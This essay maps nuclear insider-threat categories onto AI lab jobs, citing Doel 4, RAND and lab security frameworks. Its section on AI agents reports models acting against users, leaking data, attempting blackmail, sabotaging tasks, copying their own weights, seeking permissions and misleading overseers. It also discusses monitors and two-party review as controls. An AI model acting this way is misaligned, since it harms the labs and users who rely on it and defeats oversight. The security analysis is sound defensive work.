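# Insider threat categories from nuclear security applied to AI lab staff

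## The nuclear insider categories

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation, such as an employee or contractor, will use that access to harm it or help others harm it. Nuclear security, the field that tries to prevent theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear plants, has dealt with this danger for decades. Its planners sort insiders by what they are willing to do. Some might only pass on information, others might disable an alarm as long as nobody could tell who did it, and a few might use force.

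Companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI developers or AI labs, also face insider threats. Some of their staff can copy a trained model or change how it behaves, and many more know how the company builds its models. Whether the nuclear categories fit these people depends on how the categories are defined. The fullest public definitions come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states protect nuclear material. Its 2020 guide, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, updates a 2008 version and offers states non-binding advice.

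The IAEA calls anyone who performs or attempts a malicious act an adversary. An insider is a person with authorised access to nuclear material, related facilities and activities, or sensitive information, who could commit or help a harmful act. Because the definition covers anyone who could do harm, it includes nearly everyone with a badge or a login, and calling someone an insider is not an accusation. Only an insider who commits such an act with awareness, intent and motivation is an insider adversary.

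The definition covers more than employees. Vendors, contractors, inspectors and first responders count as insiders if they have occasional authorised access, which can be physical or through a remote network connection. The IAEA expects that an insider could hold any position, from the highest to the lowest.

### Design basis threats

No operator can defend a plant against every imaginable attack, so the state sets a design basis threat, which is an official description of the adversaries, inside and outside, that a protection system must be able to defeat. The operator uses that description to design its defences, and evaluators then test them against it.

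The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule that revised US requirements after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is unusually open about how the regulator decides which attacks nuclear facilities must be able to defend against. The Commission wrote that it did not intend a worst case, because there is no theoretical limit to the attacks people can conceive. Its staff look at tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, and law-enforcement and intelligence agencies comment on the result. To set the size of the attacking force, analysts reviewed hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. The public rule gives only general characteristics of the threat, with the weapons and other specifics listed in restricted documents.

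The description also divides the work between the operator and the state. Most public comments on the American rule called for protection against air attack, including about 820 that called for steel shields or similar barriers around reactors. The Commission still left air attack out because, in its view, active defence against aircraft takes military weapons, which a private security force cannot reasonably be expected to have.

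A design basis threat must specify what insiders will do. If it covered only outsiders, a plant with good fences, guards and alarms would pass every test, even though one guard who chose to ignore an alarm could defeat those defences. It must also specify how far an insider will go, because the right defence depends on it. If an employee would only describe the guards' routine to outsiders, the operator can limit who knows the routine. If the employee would switch off an alarm, the operator might need a second person in the room or a reliable record of who touched the switch. If the employee would attack a colleague, that second person is a potential victim. The IAEA therefore recommends using its categories to write the design basis threat and to devise the scenarios that test a plant's defences.

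### The categories

An unwitting insider is an insider whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge. This person does not want to do harm and is not an insider adversary. The IAEA gives the example of an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source, giving the adversary information or access to the network.

A passive insider is an adversary who gives information to another adversary and does nothing else. The IAEA assumes that such a person would probably stop if the chance of being identified were high.

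An active non-violent insider uses stealth or deceit to carry out a malicious act alone or to help someone else do so. Such an insider might steal material, open a door for outsiders, or disable or ignore an alarm. They may also pass on information, but an insider who does only that is passive.

The IAEA's most useful assumption in this scheme is that an active non-violent insider might risk detection but would probably not risk identification. Detection means that somebody notices something has happened, for example because an alarm sounds or a stock count comes up short, while identification means that somebody knows who did it. A camera that shows a door opening provides detection. A door that opens only to a personal badge and records whose badge it was comes much closer to identification, so if the IAEA's assumption holds, it should deter active non-violent insiders whom an alarm alone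 would not.

An active violent insider resembles the non-violent one but is also willing to use physical force against people. The IAEA says an insider may move from non-violent to violent depending on the circumstances. For example, someone who planned to slip out unseen may turn violent when a colleague walks in. The categories therefore describe a person's conduct at a given moment rather than a fixed type of person.

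Any insider adversary may act alone or in collusion with another insider adversary or an outsider. The IAEA uses "collusion" to mean working together towards an illegal or malicious end. A passive insider always has a partner, because someone must receive the information. Two active insiders working together are a harder problem, since each may have what the other lacks, and the IAEA treats evaluating defences against them as a separate task.

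These are planning assumptions. The IAEA uses the word "likely" when describing who would give up an attempt and when, and it gives no statistics on how often real insiders did. A person who is under enough pressure, or who expects to be abroad before anyone checks the records, may not care much about being identified. The assumptions are still useful because they are specific enough for a real case to contradict them.

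### Access, authority and knowledge

The threat an insider poses depends on capability as well as willingness. The IAEA names three attributes that give insiders an advantage over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. Every insider has at least one of them. Access covers the rooms, material, equipment and computer systems a person can reach. Authority is what a person may do or order others to do. Knowledge is what a person understands about the facility and its systems, which can range from a little to expert command of the measures that protect them.

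An insider can do harm without having all three attributes of access, authority and knowledge. The guide gives the example of a manager at headquarters who can barely enter the plant, but whose position might allow him or her to send out a fake order for a delivery to some place outside it. Subordinates would then move the material, believing the order was genuine. An insider may also feign authority or knowledge. A system that monitors only the people who can physically reach what it protects will miss both kinds of insider. This matters for AI labs, where the three attributes vary a great deal from job to job.

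Together, the attributes give insiders choices that outsiders rarely have. Insiders can pick the weakest target and the best moment to act, such as during maintenance or while material is in transit, and they can take their time.

Because insiders can be patient, nuclear security distinguishes between abrupt and protracted theft. Abrupt theft is the removal of a target, or of a significant quantity of nuclear material, in a single act. Protracted theft is repeated removal, possibly in small quantities and from more than one place. The thief may carry each amount out of the facility separately, or hide the amounts inside and take them all out together later. Each removal may be too small for the measuring systems to detect. States also grade nuclear material into three categories by how attractive and dangerous it is, and protect the lower categories less. A thief can therefore accumulate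 enough low-category material to equal a higher category that they could never have taken directly.

### Motives

The IAEA lists five motives, which can occur in combination: money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion. Insiders may develop a motive alone, sometimes in connection with a mental health problem, or an outsider may recruit them for their access, authority or knowledge. Coercion, for example through blackmail, differs from the other motives because the insider may not want the outcome.

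An insider's motive does not determine their category. A coerced insider might be passive and only answer questions, or active and open a door. An employee seeking revenge could leak a document or wreck a machine. Security planners consider motive and category separately because colleagues and screeners may notice signs of a motive, such as debts or grievances, before anything happens, while the category determines which physical and technical barriers will work once the person has decided to act.

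### The categories in American law

Binding US regulations include a version of these distinctions. Section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*, contains two design basis threats, one for radiological sabotage and one for the theft or diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material. As of July 2026, each included insiders in two ways.

The American regulation covers insiders in two ways. First, they may help in a violent external assault by trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. This knowledgeable inside assistance may be passive, active or both. Passive assistance includes providing information, while active assistance includes helping people get in and out, disabling alarms and communications, and taking part in a violent attack. The IAEA splits active insiders into non-violent and violent, but the regulation puts both under "active".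 Second, insiders are a separate item, which is listed in the public text only as "An internal threat" and requires no outside assault. A cyber attack is a further item, which the Commission added in 2007.

In 2005 Congress told the Commission to consider help from several people employed at a plant. The Commission then deleted the word "individual" from the passage on inside assistance, so the rule no longer specifies how many insiders there may be. It rejected a commenter's proposal to cover first responders and members of the National Guard, the state-based military reserve, as possible inside helpers. The Commission replied that these people are not part of the operator's workforce, that it has no authority over them, and that they do not get unescorted access to the protected area. An adversary who infiltrated such an organisation would count as external.

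The IAEA draws this boundary differently, counting first responders with periodic authorised access as potential insiders. Neither approach is plainly wrong, since the Commission was considering whom a plant operator can fairly be held responsible for, while the IAEA was considering who could do damage. An AI lab that relies on outside contractors or another company's data centres would have to choose between these two criteria.

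### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 the fourth reactor at the Doel nuclear plant in northern Belgium shut down automatically after its steam turbine lost its lubricating oil. First inspections found that the oil had drained through a valve. The regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control, thought the probable cause was "voluntary manual intervention", World Nuclear News reported in *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine* (2014). It saw no effect on the safety of workers or the public. About 65,000 litres drained in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, so fast that much of the oil had gone by the time the alarm sounded.

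The damaged turbine weighed 1,700 tonnes, and its repair in Germany cost 30 million euros, as AFP reported in *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014). The reactor came back on line on 19 December, four and a half months after the shutdown. Ten years later, the Belgian broadcaster BRF put the combined cost of the repair and lost production at just under 140 million euros.

Nobody has proved that an insider was responsible. According to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014), the operator, Electrabel, stated that no outsiders had entered the plant but declined to comment on whether an employee had caused the leak on purpose. Someone had opened the valve by hand and, according to BRF, made sure its sign still read "closed". If the operator was right about outsiders, this was an active non-violent insider, who had access, knew enough to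 choose the valve, and used deceit but no force against anyone. The conduct also fits the IAEA's guess about nerve rather well, since whoever did it must have expected the plant to notice a ruined turbine and took care only to hide who was responsible.

That care helped the culprit avoid being identified. Badge permissions at the time did not match individual employees closely enough, and the area had too few cameras, so the pool of suspects stayed too wide, and investigators closed the file in 2022. The motive is also unknown, and nobody ever claimed the act. The head of Belgium's threat-analysis body said in 2014 that the inquiry was focusing on terrorism, while the head of the nuclear regulator, Jan Bens, told members of parliament that prosecutors had excluded nothing. An employee with a grudge remained a possibility. Alex Polfliet, an energy expert, has since argued in a book that the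 plant had a problem with radicalised staff, citing two earlier attempts to sabotage pumps. BRF judged his evidence worrying but not proof, and Bens had told parliament in 2014 that a review of earlier unexplained events had so far found nothing alarming.

The regulator acted without knowing who the culprit was. According to the parliamentary record, *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales* ("State of the safety of the Belgian nuclear power plants"), compiled by the Belgian member of parliament Leen Dierick (2015), Bens explained that prosecutors wanted to find and convict the culprit, whereas his agency wanted to make sure that nobody could do the same thing again. Jean-Marc Nollet, an opposition member, objected that security could not be at its maximum until the culprit was known, which was a fair point because the person might still have been working there. Bens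 answered that other people could commit sabotage too. A design basis threat rests on the same reasoning, since the operator defends against a kind of conduct without waiting to identify a particular person.

The regulator required more cameras, a new badge system and a "four eyes" rule. The "four eyes" rule is a form of the two-person rule, under which a sensitive action requires two authorised people. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* described it as a requirement to enter certain areas in pairs. Bens described it as a double visual check on all operations, which had previously covered only some delicate ones. Nearly all of these measures make identification more likely, so they are the right ones against someone who fears identification. With two people at every task, however, more staff received a dose of radiation, and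 Bens expected to review which operations really needed the rule. He also conceded a gap in the vetting of staff, whom the authorities screened every five years. Dierick records that Bens took Doel 4 as evidence that such a check cannot catch someone who becomes a threat between screenings.

The sabotaged turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The IAEA tells planners to identify sabotage targets by asking what could lead to an unacceptable release of radiation, and a turbine does not rank high by that test. The sabotage still took a reactor out of service while Belgium was short of electricity. For AI labs as well as nuclear plants, sorting insiders into categories is of limited use until the defender has decided which losses to protect against.

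### What an AI lab has to protect

An AI lab's most obvious asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without the lab's help, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards. Weights are the closest thing a lab has to a store of nuclear material, and a thief could take them all at once or piece by piece. Nuclear accounting detects theft by finding that material is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab has to detect the theft by monitoring the act of copying or the movement of data.

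Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Some of this knowledge is recorded in code and internal documents, but much of it is in people's heads, where an exit search can't find it. It is suited to protracted theft because small disclosures can together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

The third asset is integrity, the assurance that a model and its training process are what the developer believes them to be. An insider can sabotage a model without taking anything out of the building, by tampering with training data, code or the instructions that steer the finished model. The effects may be much harder to see than an empty oil tank, because an altered model can keep working normally in most respects.

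Although the IAEA lists sensitive information as a possible target of theft, it defines a passive insider as someone who assists an outsider, for example by describing the guards at a nuclear plant. The harm comes later, when the outsider acts. At an AI lab, the information can itself be the valuable thing. A researcher who explains an unpublished training method to a competitor counts as passive because they have only provided information, but the loss is complete by the end of the conversation.

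## Access, authority and knowledge in AI lab jobs

At a frontier AI developer, pretraining researchers design the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training researchers then shape how the model behaves. Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities or study their internal workings. Machine learning (ML) platform engineers maintain the software that trains and runs the models, and infrastructure administrators manage the servers, storage, networks and user accounts that the software depends on. Security engineers build the defences, and internal investigators look into suspected leaks and misconduct by colleagues. Executives decide what the company releases. Office and support staff, such as receptionists and cleaners, can walk through much of the building.

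### Who can reach the weights

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how labs should protect model weights, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two insider threat specialists. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. RAND listed urgent measures that labs had not fully adopted by mid-2024, including moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and starting insider threat programmes.

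That list describes the industry as it was in 2024, and two leading labs have since published accounts of tighter controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the measures introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though in May 2025 it called these limits preliminary. The file is so large that, under a low enough limit, copying it out would take long enough for somebody to probably notice.

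OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes similar controls on unreleased models. OpenAI encrypts the weights, requires several people to approve access and keeps detailed logs. Only authorised staff may work with a model's parameters through the company's interfaces, and OpenAI regularly reviews who has that permission. It also screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors its internal systems for unusual activity.

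Neither document gives the number of people who can reach the weights. The closest public figure is RAND's recommendation that at most 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 be able to make copies. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable. As part of its answer, RAND notes that most people who use the weights do not need to read the whole file, so a lab can give them an interface that lets them do their work without being able to copy it.

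Anthropic distinguishes "basic" from "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request it for a limited time. A skilled hacker in the marketing department would therefore count as basic. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders. Everyone who opened the weights still needed two-party approval, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections would stop a determined thief among them.

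### Grading the jobs

Labs disclose less about authority than about access, although OpenAI has published who decides on safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

The table below grades each job. High access to weights means being able to read or copy the full file, run the systems that hold it, or get such access on request. Medium means working with the weights through a restricted interface, and low means neither. High access to insights means knowing unpublished methods first-hand. High authority means being able to approve access, releases or changes to important systems, while medium means making changes or recommendations that others review. High knowledge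 of security means knowing how the defences work and where they are weak, and low means knowing only what every user encounters.

The grades are judgements. If a cell names a source, the grade is based on information from that source, though some of the information from RAND describes how a lab should work. "Inferred" means the grade is based on what the job usually involves.

| Job | Access to weights | Access to algorithmic insights | Authority to approve or change things | Knowledge of the security system |
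|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | High. Inferred: training runs produce the weights. | High. RAND: researchers who improve models need to know the architecture. | Medium. Inferred: changes experiments, but others approve large runs. | Low. Inferred: meets the controls as a user. |
| Post-training researcher | Medium. RAND: fine-tuning does not require a readable copy. | High. Inferred: devises methods that shape behaviour. | Medium. Inferred: alters the model's behaviour, subject to review. | Low. Inferred: meets the controls as a user. |
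| Safety researcher | High. RAND: popular tools for studying a model's internals give full access. | Medium. Inferred: knows the model well, but not always the training recipe. | Medium. OpenAI: safety advisers recommend, leadership decides. | Medium. Inferred: some build the monitors that watch AI models. |
| ML platform engineer | High. Inferred: writes the code that loads and saves weights. | High. RAND: engineers who make models more efficient need the architecture. | Medium. Anthropic: some code changes need extra reviews. | Medium. Inferred: maintains software that contains some of the controls. |
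| Infrastructure administrator | High. RAND: the security of the weights depends on staff who manage storage. | Medium. Inferred: can reach code and documents without necessarily understanding them. | High. Inferred: changes accounts, permissions and network rules. | High. Inferred: runs many of the systems that enforce and record access. |
| Security engineer | Medium. Inferred: guards the weights and tests the interfaces to them. | Low. Inferred: has little need for training methods. | High. RAND: security staff review sensitive actions before they go ahead. | High. RAND: the security team certifies the interfaces to the weights. |
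| Internal investigator | Low. Inferred: needs logs, not model files. | Medium. Inferred: reads staff messages and documents during an inquiry. | Medium. Inferred: opens inquiries and recommends action. | High. Inferred: knows what the company records about its staff. |
| Executive | Low. Inferred: seldom needs the file in person. | Medium. Inferred: hears results and plans, with less technical detail. | High. OpenAI: leadership accepts or rejects proposed safeguards. | Medium. Inferred: hears about weaknesses and decides budgets. |
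| Office or support worker | Low. Inferred: has no login to the weights. | Low. Inferred: may overhear or see fragments. | Low. Inferred: approves little beyond visitors and deliveries. | Medium. Inferred: knows the doors, guards and visitor routines. |

Only ten of the table's 36 grades are based on a source, so the table is a starting point for comparing jobs and does not replace a lab's own list of permissions. The grade for post-training researchers is especially uncertain. RAND describes an interface that would let them adjust a model without reading its weights, but at a lab without one, their access would be high.

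No job scores high in every column. The infrastructure administrator comes closest, and the ML platform engineer scores high for access to both the weights and the methods behind them. An executive scores low for access to the weights and an engineer several ranks below scores high, but the executive, like the IAEA's headquarters manager, could do harm by giving orders. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each full copy of the weights, but this offers little protection if the approvers have agreed to the theft. RAND also lists cases in which an organisation's own leaders grant access to an adversary, sometimes for payment.

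The jobs with low grades at the bottom of the table can still pose a risk. RAND points out that any service with access to a room can also have access to the devices in it, whether or not its work concerns them. It cites attackers who posed as overnight cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and tampered with computers to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. They chose the disguise for the access that real cleaners have.

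The table omits some people with insider access because the lab does not employ them. RAND recommends hiring outside experts to test a lab's defences by attacking them, with access to the design and code. This access gives them a security engineer's knowledge. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards, with a secure on-site environment for the work. The IAEA counts inspectors as insiders, and by the same reasoning these assessors are insiders too. Companies that host a lab's models also employ their own administrators. Anthropic requires such partners to match its controls, including protections against insider threats, so it shares the IAEA's broad view of who counts as an insider.

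### A pretraining researcher

A pretraining researcher has high access to weights because a long training run saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals, and someone has to check whether the model is learning properly. RAND's proposed interface would let researchers do this work with less ability to copy the weights. In one version, they could run any code beside the weights but take out only a small amount of data. RAND's example gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, so one person would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to extract a one-terabyte model.

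RAND warns planners not to be reassured by so large a number, because a smaller, cruder version of the weights may work nearly as well. It advises them to assume that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file, which a single researcher could copy in about eight years. Fifty accounts using their full quotas would shorten that to two months, so the number of people with access matters even when each can take very little. For this reason, RAND also wants a fixed limit on the number of accounts.

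No quota can limit what the researcher remembers, so the high grade for insights is harder to lower. RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill. A description of the architecture is small enough to leave the building "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it. A lab could give fewer researchers access to the weights without reducing the number who could explain how it trains its models.

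The grade for authority is medium because researchers need other people's agreement. At Anthropic, a researcher cannot approve their own request for the weights but does write the justification for it. A second person who understands the experiment less well may have to take much of that justification on trust. The researcher's standing in the field could then count for as much as formal authority, as feigned knowledge or rank does for the insider the IAEA describes.

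The researcher knows little about security because they see the login, the request and the answer, but not much of what happens behind them. Anthropic's defences include honeypots, decoys that look valuable and raise an alarm when somebody accesses them. These work on insiders only if most staff do not know where the decoys are.

These grades make copying the weights much easier to trace than describing a training method over dinner, which leaves no access record. Under a two-party system, anyone who opens the weights must first record their name and reason, so the lab can begin an inquiry with a short list of suspects. If the IAEA is right that an active non-violent insider fears identification above all, this should deter most researchers from copying weights.

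### An infrastructure administrator

An infrastructure administrator may know little about how a model learns but have more power over its weights than the people who trained it. RAND's examples of employees whose mistakes could expose the weights include site reliability engineers, who keep large computer systems running, and staff who manage storage settings. RAND recommends that labs keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. This removes stray copies from researchers' machines but concentrates control among the people who run those places.

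The grade for algorithmic insights is only medium. An administrator may have access to the servers that hold a lab's code and documents but not know which files contain the important ideas. Someone with more expertise could tell them, so an insider's limited technical understanding protects the lab only while that person acts alone.

Administrators differ from researchers most in their authority. An administrator can often create accounts, grant permissions and change the rules for network traffic. Software enforces the rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and the rule's strength depends on whether anyone who maintains that software can bypass it. RAND calls it critical that nobody should be able to do so, whether through a built-in override or another route to the same files. Anthropic's 2025 account suggests how hard that is in practice, since the company listed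 "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Every large organisation has such exceptions, often for good reasons such as emergency repairs, and administrators are among the people most likely to know them.

This is also why the administrator's knowledge of security scores high. Thin records protected the saboteur at Doel 4. A lab records far more, but its logs are useful only if the suspect could not have altered them. RAND recommends protecting monitoring logs in hardware at the fourth of its five security levels, one above the level it designed with insiders in mind. That order makes sense for most employees, but it looks too late for an administrator, because someone who controls the evidence has little reason to fear being identified.

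### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND grades attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC). OC1 covers amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets indiscriminately. OC2 covers professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort. OC3 includes famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The top nations can carry out more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Each level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that describes the defences a lab would need against it. In 2024 RAND thought that no lab could yet achieve SL5.

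RAND groups a single unhappy employee with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, although the two defences only partly overlap. A syndicate has better tools and more people but starts outside, while an employee already has a badge, a login and some idea of where things are. At SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that an attacker has unexpected access, however the attacker got it. Reducing the number of people who can reach the weights helps against both threats, since an outsider who steals an employee's login gets that employee's permissions.

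RAND's grouping of insiders with crime syndicates is reasonable for planning a budget, but it describes insiders poorly. RAND defines each category to include all the capacities of those below it, but an office worker with a grudge may have none of an OC2 hacker's skills, and a crime syndicate may lack an administrator's familiarity with the lab's storage. RAND scored the feasibility of each type of attack for the most capable actor in the category, so an OC3 score can greatly overstate what a lone employee could do. The scale also puts a cleaner and an infrastructure administrator in the same category, although their access has almost nothing in common.

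The scale measures the resources behind an operation, so a lone insider at OC3 moves to a higher level once a powerful state recruits him or her. RAND's list of human methods includes bribery, extortion and training a candidate to win a sensitive job. RAND adds that recruiters can lie about whom they represent, so an employee may believe that he or she is helping a cause while working for a foreign government. Recruitment would not change the employee's access, but it would add a state's money, patience and technical help. Anthropic made the same distinction in 2025 when it excluded state-compromised insiders from the scope of its standard.

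RAND's report covers the theft of weights but not the theft of other secrets or the sabotage of a model, so it assigns no level to a researcher who explains a training method or an engineer who alters a model's instructions. The nuclear categories cover these people because they classify insiders by conduct, but they don't account for an insider's money or skill. A lab needs both kinds of description, along with the permissions attached to each job.

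### AI agents with staff access

Labs now give some of this access to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a company's internal applications. By May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, a small share of the authority that the table assigns to people. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

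Before staff resumed using the model, OpenAI added a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user. The company tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had acted against its users' intentions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions involved access to a tool for Linear, a project-tracking service, which suggests how closely an agent's working environment can resemble an employee's.

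OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had shown that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's governance framework already links model containment to staff misconduct. Its entry on insider threats covers, in one short passage, both screening personnel and running models in isolated environments with restricted outward connections.

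*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for treating models as insiders. Three of its four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. The memo reduces insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can do damage, intentionally or otherwise. AI models increasingly have such access. In experiments, models have also leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, and some have tried to gain extra permissions or mislead the people overseeing them. The memo argues that many official programmes may miss this risk altogether because they define an insider as a person. It recommends testing a model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and deciding in advance what behaviour should make it lose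 access.

The memo is about government agencies and their contractors, and its examples come largely from the American military and intelligence services. An AI lab's position differs somewhat because it can retrain a model that misbehaves. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it need not appear in ordinary use, though they mention occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. Their recommendations are sensible given that evidence, but it does not fully support their statement that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind.

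The American government's definition of insider threat includes unwitting harm, so the memo does not have to settle whether a model intends anything. The IAEA's "insider adversary" must act on purpose, and whether a model can do so is disputed. A model that an outsider tricks into revealing a file would fit the unwitting insider category fairly well. A model that hides its own actions looks more like an active non-violent insider, but the IAEA's prediction about that category concerns people who fear identification, and a model has no career or liberty to lose.

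A lab also has powers over a model that it lacks over its staff. It can record everything an agent does, suspend every copy at once and, as OpenAI did, replay an episode to see whether a new safeguard would have stopped it. But copies of one model may share the same fault, so having one copy approve a change that another wrote may protect the lab much less than review by a second employee would. The two-person rule is useful because employees who check each other's work have separate motives and make different mistakes.

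## Researchers who pass on information: a RAND study and the OpenAI dismissals

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework of RAND's 2024 report on model weights to the algorithmic insights that researchers carry in their heads. It covers know-how from pretraining and post-training, along with techniques that make a finished model run cheaply or answer better. It excludes raw data, model weights and anything already public.

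According to the study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A lab that gained no new know-how for two years would have needed roughly eight times as much computing power as its rivals to match them.

### How the experts rated the threats

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten in person and ten asynchronously. Before the workshop, they filled in worksheets about which attacks were feasible at each of RAND's five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and how well various defences would work. RAND's staff also interviewed eight experts, searched the literature for real cases, and took comments from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

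The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining an insight without authorisation. Thirty-eight come from the 2024 report. The six new ones are:

- drawing secrets out of someone in conversation
- the knowledge that former employees take with them
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks what it knows

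All but the last work because an insight can be small enough to say, see or overhear.

The participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. This is an espionage term for getting information through people by paying, deceiving or pressuring them. The participants also worried about employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk, because technical controls alone cannot stop such leaks.

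Brass-Gershovich and colleagues produced these ratings by combining experts' yes-or-no answers on whether an attack was feasible and converting them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought a given class of attacker could carry out the attack. The ratings don't measure how often anyone has done so, how likely the next attempt is to succeed, or how much a lab would lose.

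The panel was strong on security engineering and security leadership, and three participants specialised in human intelligence attacks, but only one had expertise in AI research. The group was probably better at judging how a spy would approach a researcher than at judging what a rival lab could do with the information. Professional background also influenced opinions. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that expensive physical protections were worth having, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential. Both groups agreed overwhelmingly that insiders and human intelligence were primary risks, which makes that finding more reliable than most of the others, although it still reflects expert opinion in May 2025.

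### When telling is the theft

Suppose an employee at a nuclear plant tells a gang when the guards change shifts. The gang still has to get through the fence, reach the nuclear material and carry it away, and the guards have a chance to stop them at each step. If managers learn of the leak in time, they can reschedule the shift changes.

Suppose a pretraining researcher spends half an hour on the phone telling a friend at a rival lab which change to the training process made the newest model much better. The friend doesn't need to break into anything, and after the call the researcher's employer can't stop the theft or undo what the friend has learned.

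A researcher could realistically pass on an insight in half an hour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a 30-minute call as their example of how someone might share one when they sorted participants' comments about insights. They also counted knowledge of what does not work as an insight. A researcher who mentions that three costly experiments failed can save a competitor the expense of repeating them, without revealing anything that sounds like a secret method.

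An employee who tips off attackers and a researcher who passes on an algorithmic insight both count as passive insiders, but only the researcher has completed a theft. A security planner who applied the nuclear category unchanged to an AI lab would rely partly on stopping the attack that follows a tip-off, but an algorithmic insight can be stolen without any attack.

The argument does not apply to every insight. Some fit in a few sentences, such as a new way of wording instructions to a model. Others are training systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code to build, which is too much to pass on in conversation. An insider would have to copy files, which is active conduct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models,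 is a compact idea, and workshop participants said an idea like that could leak in a conversation at a party.

A more serious objection is that a recipient may know a method but be unable to use it, so the theft is incomplete until somebody builds something with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent. A recipient without them may have to sell the recipe to somebody better equipped, or settle for using it to fix one weakness.

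This objection is right about the harm, but the lab has still lost its secret to theft even if the recipient cannot exploit it. A nuclear plant has likewise lost its stolen material even if the thief cannot process it. The objection does change which recipients a lab should worry about most. A rival lab already has the computers, data and staff to use a good idea almost immediately, while a lone hobbyist could do little with a method for training an enormous model. Techniques for improving a finished model are an exception, since a small team can apply some of them with few resources to models that anyone can download.

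The Chinese company DeepSeek used better algorithms to reduce the computing it needed, but it still needed a great deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as a lab whose algorithms helped make up for limited hardware, and they do not suggest that it stole them. DeepSeek reported spending 5.6 million dollars on computing for one model's final training run. That figure left out earlier research, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over 500 million dollars.

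Insights also lose value over time, because another lab may discover the same thing independently or a better method may replace it. Advantages can last anywhere from weeks to years. At the average pace of progress from 2012 to 2023, a method that halved the computing power needed would give an otherwise equal rival the equivalent of about eight months of ordinary progress. A lab that keeps such a method secret for a year may already have had most of the benefit.

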